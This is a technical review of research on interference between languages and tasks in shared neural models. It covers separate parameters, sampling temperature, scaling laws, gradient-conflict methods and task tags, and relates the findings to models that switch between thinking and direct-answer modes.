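In *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (2020), Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov trained small transformers on Wikipedia to fill in missing words. For each of six languages, they trained one model on that language alone and another on that language plus English. They then fine-tuned the models to recognise names, label parts of speech and answer questions. The single-language models scored higher in every language except Swahili. Earlier work had mostly reported such losses in languages with plenty of text, but Telugu, with only 300,000 sentences, had the largest drop in name recognition, from 82.1 alone to 76.2 with English.

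Cutting the French and Russian text to 100,000 sentences each barely changed the English name recognition scores, although the researchers had expected the amount of text in the other language to matter. The English score went from 78.6 to 78.4 with French as the partner and from 75.8 to 75.9 with Russian. Training with English lowered the French score from 88.0 to 86.5 with all the French text, but raised it from 81.7 to 83.2 with the reduced text, probably because a model trained on so little text overfits.

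Adding a related language didn't help either. Adding Marathi to the English–Hindi model and Kannada to the English–Telugu model changed the Hindi and Telugu scores by half a point at most.

The distance between the two languages mattered, since English did worse with Russian than with French. The difference was almost as large with 100,000 sentences of each, so it doesn't depend on having much Russian text. Part of the difference may come from the shared vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, which has to cover two alphabets in the Russian model.

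Gradient conflict followed the same pattern. Early in training, the gradients for English had a negative cosine similarity with those for Arabic and French, while the gradients for two batches of English had a positive one. Arabic conflicted with English more than French did. This correlation fits the interference explanation but does not prove it.

### Separate layers for each language

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov learned a separate pruning mask for each language to find out which weights it needed. The masks for the two languages in a model were more similar in attention weights than in feed-forward weights, and more similar in the lower layers than in the upper ones. The researchers then gave each language its own copy of one component in every layer. The adapters in this study are small extra layers, not low-rank corrections. The last column shows name recognition in one language after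 fine-tuning on labelled examples only in the other.

| Model | Names | Parts of speech | Questions | Names, no examples in that language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language only | 86.9 | 91.4 | 62.0 | – |
| Two languages, everything shared | 84.7 | 88.4 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
| Separate feed-forward networks | 86.5 | 90.5 | 60.9 | 13.8 |
| Separate attention | 84.8 | 89.6 | 59.4 | 16.7 |
| Separate adapters | 85.0 | 89.6 | 59.6 | 57.0 |
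| One shared adapter | 84.8 | 88.5 | 59.1 | 57.8 |
| Separate adapters, meta-learning | 86.1 | 90.3 | 61.4 | 61.5 |

Separate feed-forward networks recovered 68–82% of what the shared model had lost. This is good evidence that shared weights caused much of the loss, and it supports Path-Lock Expert's choice to duplicate the feed-forward network. It doesn't fully settle that choice, because a feed-forward network in these models has about twice as many weights as the attention in the same layer. The shared adapter only partly controls for size. It helped less than separate adapters, but two separate adapters store twice as many weights.

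However, training in one language no longer helped much with the others. The name recognition score in languages without fine-tuning examples fell from 57.4 to 13.8, probably because fine-tuning in one language never trained the feed-forward networks of the others. Path-Lock Expert could have a milder form of this problem. Its experts start as copies of a trained network, but the direct expert may not learn some of the mathematics in the thinking examples.

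The last row of the table keeps the separate adapters but changes how they learn. When training on language i, the software first tries a step on the shared weights θ,

θ′ = θ − β ∇L_train(θ, φᵢ),

where φᵢ is that language's adapter and β is a learning rate. It then adjusts φᵢ to lower the average loss of θ′ on validation text in all the model's languages, and only afterwards updates θ itself. The adapter therefore learns to make training on its own language useful for the others.

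With meta-learning, small adapters did about as well as separate feed-forward networks, and transfer between languages was better than in the fully shared model. Meta-learned adapters have the same number of weights as ordinary ones, so their improvement over ordinary adapters came from training. On recognizing names and answering questions, this improvement was larger than the difference between a shared adapter and separate ones.

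### Model size and sampling in translation

Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, tested five factors: the size of the model, the amount of data for the language of interest, that language's share of training, the number of other languages, and their similarity to it. Most of the experiments translated from English, with a tag to indicate the target language. The researchers measured interference as

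I = (L_alone − L_multi) / L_alone,

where L_alone is the test loss of a model trained on one language pair and L_multi is the loss of the multilingual model on the same pair. A negative value means that the other languages did harm.

Similarity between languages had little effect when there was enough data. The researchers trained models to translate into Spanish and one other language, with 15.2 million sentence pairs for each. French, Czech, Russian and Chinese all affected Spanish translation about equally. French helped more than Chinese only when Spanish had 118,000 pairs and the model was large enough. Dividing a fixed amount of non-Spanish data among one, four or fourteen languages also made little difference, though more languages helped slightly when Spanish data was scarce.

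Model size had a much larger effect. When 15.2 million Spanish pairs made up a fifth of the training data, interference was severe in models with 11 and 44 million parameters and absent in the model with 176 million. With 704 million parameters, the other languages clearly improved Spanish. A 176-million-parameter model with 15.2 million Spanish pairs showed nearly the same pattern as a 44-million-parameter model with a quarter of the data. The ratio of parameters to data therefore seems to matter more than either number alone.

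A developer with a fixed model and dataset can still change how often each language appears in training. If a language has D sentence pairs, the software samples it with a probability proportional to

D^(1/T),

where T is the sampling temperature. Czech had 51.8 million pairs and Gujarati 156,000. At T = 1, Czech appears 332 times as often as Gujarati, but at T = 5 only 3.2 times as often. Most earlier work used T = 5. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations, for four of the fifteen languages.

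| Model | Czech | Chinese | German | Gujarati |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million, one language | 19.6 | 27.3 | 24.1 | 1.6 |
| 11 million, all languages, T = 1 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| 176 million, one language | 23.1 | 30.7 | 25.9 | 1.0 |
| 176 million, all languages, T = 1 | 22.4 | 29.8 | 24.1 | 8.2 |
| 704 million, one language | 22.9 | 30.7 | 25.8 | 1.3 |
| 704 million, all languages, T = 1 | 23.4 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 10.3 |
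| 704 million, all languages, T = 5 | 21.9 | 30.1 | 26.7 | 13.0 |

Some interference remained at 176 million parameters, where the seven languages with the most data scored 0.5–1.8 points below their single-language models at T = 1. At 704 million, the multilingual model beat the best single-language model of any size in all fifteen languages. Changing only the sampling to T = 5 put the five languages with the most data below their single-language models again. A developer who tested only T = 5 might have concluded that the languages needed separate weights.

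Part of the loss in the small models comes from training on less German, not from interference. Every model trained for up to 100,000 steps, whether it learned one language or fifteen, and German made up only 2.4% of the combined data, so the multilingual models saw much less of it. In the smallest model, raising T to 5 increased the German score from 15.7 to 18.1, still well below the 24.1 it reached when it learned only German.

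### What each added language costs

Later studies estimate how much a model has to grow to make room for more languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted the loss on one language with

L = L_∞ + A K^φ / N^α + B K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens for each language. L_∞ is the loss that no amount of training would remove, and the remaining letters are fitted constants. They found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04. The positive φ means that each added language uses up some of the model's capacity, while the negative ψ means that each language needs slightly less data of its own because it also learns from the others.

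According to this formula, a model can take on four times as many languages without getting worse at the original ones if it has 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total data. Each language then needs 32% less data. Training computation rises by a factor of 1.4 × 2.74 = 3.8, so sharing one model saves little computation compared with training four separate models. It saves much more storage, since four models would need four times the parameters.

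Longpre and colleagues also found that languages with the same script or family helped each other more, or harmed each other less. This agrees with Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov's comparison of French and Russian, but not with Shaham and colleagues' results for well-resourced languages. The difference may be due to the task, because Shaham and colleagues' experiments on similarity all translated from English, so even unrelated target languages shared a source language.

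To control for the amount of training text, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, compared models trained on 12 and 200 languages at points where both had been trained on equal amounts of text in each of the original 12. The feed-forward layers had between 1 and 32 experts, and a learned router chose one for each token. Moving to 200 languages raised the loss on the original languages by 0.080 with a single expert and by 0.014 with 32 experts, an increase 83% smaller. In repeated runs at one model size, the increase was 84%, 83% and 66% smaller.

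Nobody assigned these experts to particular languages, so the result is not evidence for a fixed division like Path-Lock Expert's. A model with 32 experts stores far more weights than a dense model, although it uses about the same number for each token. The benefit could come from separation, from the added capacity or from both. Larger dense models also had a smaller penalty, which suggests that capacity accounts for at least part of the benefit.

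The average can also hide declines in individual languages. When Dag and colleagues expanded one model from 50 languages to 200, restoring the average loss on the original 50 took 1.92 times the computation. At that point, 32 of the 50 were still worse than before. A configuration with 2.32 times the computation restored all of them.

More data doesn't always prevent performance from falling as languages are added. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) studied models that rewrite informal spellings in standard form. With twelve languages, performance fell by about 40% when each language added its own training data, and by about 52% when the total data was fixed. The experiments don't show whether the cause was fewer weights per language, less training per language or conflict between the languages' representations.

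*There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity a model needs to represent languages well, under the paper's own definition of "well", grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Its experiments still found a decline as languages were added, and the decline varied with the data, the computing power and the method of evaluation. The proof shows that good representations exist, as in the mode-bit example, but not that ordinary training will find them.

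### Methods that alter conflicting gradients

If conflicting gradients were the main obstacle, removing the conflict from each training step should help. Gradient surgery and several related methods try to do this, so they can be used to test the optimisation explanation.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, compared five such methods with a simple alternative, which minimises

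w L_French + (1 − w) L_Chinese

for a fixed weight w. They trained models to translate from English into both languages and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. This traced out a trade-off curve showing the best result in one language for each result in the other. Every specialised method landed on that curve, so a suitable fixed weight would have done equally well. The methods' own task weights barely changed during most training runs.

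The simple method did better with French and Romanian, which had 41 million and 610,000 examples respectively. A 30:70 weighting gave the best test results in both languages, while the specialised methods used nearly equal weights and did worse. The training losses still showed a trade-off, so the difference came from how well the models handled new sentences.

The specialised methods are also slower, because most of them calculate a separate gradient for each task. One of them cut training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. Xin and colleagues used a similar amount of computation to make the ordinary model four times as deep, which improved the whole trade-off curve. In the earlier one-weight example, changing the weighting moved the loss from one mode to the other, whereas a larger network can reduce both losses without assigning any of its weights to either task.

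*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion in image recognition and reinforcement learning. No specialised method consistently beat a plain, unweighted sum of the losses, as long as the plain version also used standard techniques against overfitting and instability. Kurin and colleagues suspect that the specialised methods mostly work by reducing overfitting. Xin and colleagues instead attribute many of the reported gains to poorly tuned baselines. In their tests, searching only a few learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as repeating a run with a different random seed.

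These results show that conflict between gradients is a poor guide to what would improve a model, though they don't show that ordinary training finds the best possible shared weights. Poor tuning could also explain part of a dense model's disadvantage against one with separate parameters.

### One decoder for every task

Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022) tested parameter separation and gradient conflict together in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* They used T5, which has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. One version had a separate decoder for each task. Another had a single decoder and identified the task with a tag in the input, much as a control token selects a mode. In both versions, all tasks shared the encoder.

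The single decoder did better on average. It scored 75.6 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, compared with 73.2 for separate decoders. On DecaNLP, a more varied collection, it scored 60.5 compared with 57.4. Nearly all of the difference on DecaNLP came from two of the nine tasks, and separate decoders were slightly better at translation and summarisation. Part of the difference on GLUE came from a poor match between the pretrained decoder and certain tasks, which the researchers could reduce by training the separate decoders from scratch.

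Mueller and colleagues also compared training the text-to-text model on all the GLUE tasks together with training it on each task alone. By the scores they list, the shared model is about one point better on average. They report it as about two points worse because their table gives the single-task average as 77.6, but the listed scores average 74.5.

Gradient conflict rarely predicted these results. The encoder's gradients conflicted in direction about equally in all versions. Their relative sizes differed more, but these differences did not match performance. Removing the task tags slightly reduced the conflict in direction towards the end of training, yet the average GLUE score fell from 75.6 to 69.7 because the model had lost information about what to do.

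Short, fixed tags also worked better than varied instructions in ordinary language, which scored 73.7. In another test, accuracy was lower when several tasks used the same words as answer labels. Thinking and direct answers share nearly all of their vocabulary, so these two modes could be harder to separate than tasks with distinct outputs.

### From languages to modes

The multilingual results suggest that a large language model should have enough capacity for two modes. Shaham and colleagues' 176-million-parameter model had about two weights per training sentence pair and showed no interference in Spanish. In the largest experiments in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Qwen2.5-7B had about 50,000 weights per training example. A reasoning example can be hundreds of times as long as a sentence, and the model also needs its weights for what it learned earlier, but the difference is still very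 large.

However, languages differ mainly in their words and grammar, while a thinking answer and a direct answer can contain the same mathematics in the same language. The modes should therefore gain more than languages do from sharing parameters. They may also be harder to keep apart. A few words of French show that the next word should be French, but the first lines of a direct solution could also be the start of a long deliberation.

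Most of these studies also measure loss, translation quality or accuracy rather than whether the model obeyed the tag. The closest parallel to leakage is a translation model that writes in the wrong language despite a correct tag. Loss is a poor measure of this failure because the model is always given the correct earlier words when it predicts the next one. A model that begins its own translations in the wrong language could still predict the second half of a reference translation well.

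Shaham and colleagues suggest one way that training could lead a model to neglect the tag. If one language dominates the data, the model has little incentive to pay attention to the tag for the other. A simple calculation shows how small that incentive can be. Suppose a model ignores the tag and guesses the language at the first word, after which the language is obvious. The average cost per sentence is

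H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of sentences in language i. With equal amounts of Spanish and French, H is 0.69. With 118,000 Spanish pairs and 15.2 million French ones, it is only 0.045, so reading the tag would hardly lower the loss. If the 15.2 million pairs are divided equally among four languages, H rises to 1.42. The model then has a good reason to learn what tags mean, which may be why Spanish benefited slightly from having more languages in the mixture.

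Better sampling could correct this without separate weights. For hybrid-thinking models, the equivalent is to include enough direct answers and pair them with thinking answers to the same questions, as KRAFTON did. But even with balanced data, shared vocabulary and grammar might still lead a translation model into the wrong language later in a sentence.

Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov showed that training adapters with meta-learning can work as well as adding a much larger set of language-specific weights in separate feed-forward networks. Their models only filled in words, labelled text and selected answers, so the experiments did not test whether either remedy prevents output in the wrong language. A direct test would train a shared translation model with balanced sampling and another with language-specific layers on the same sentence pairs, then count how often each wrote in the wrong language.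 Software can identify the language of a sentence fairly reliably, so the result would be easier to interpret than a count of words such as "wait".
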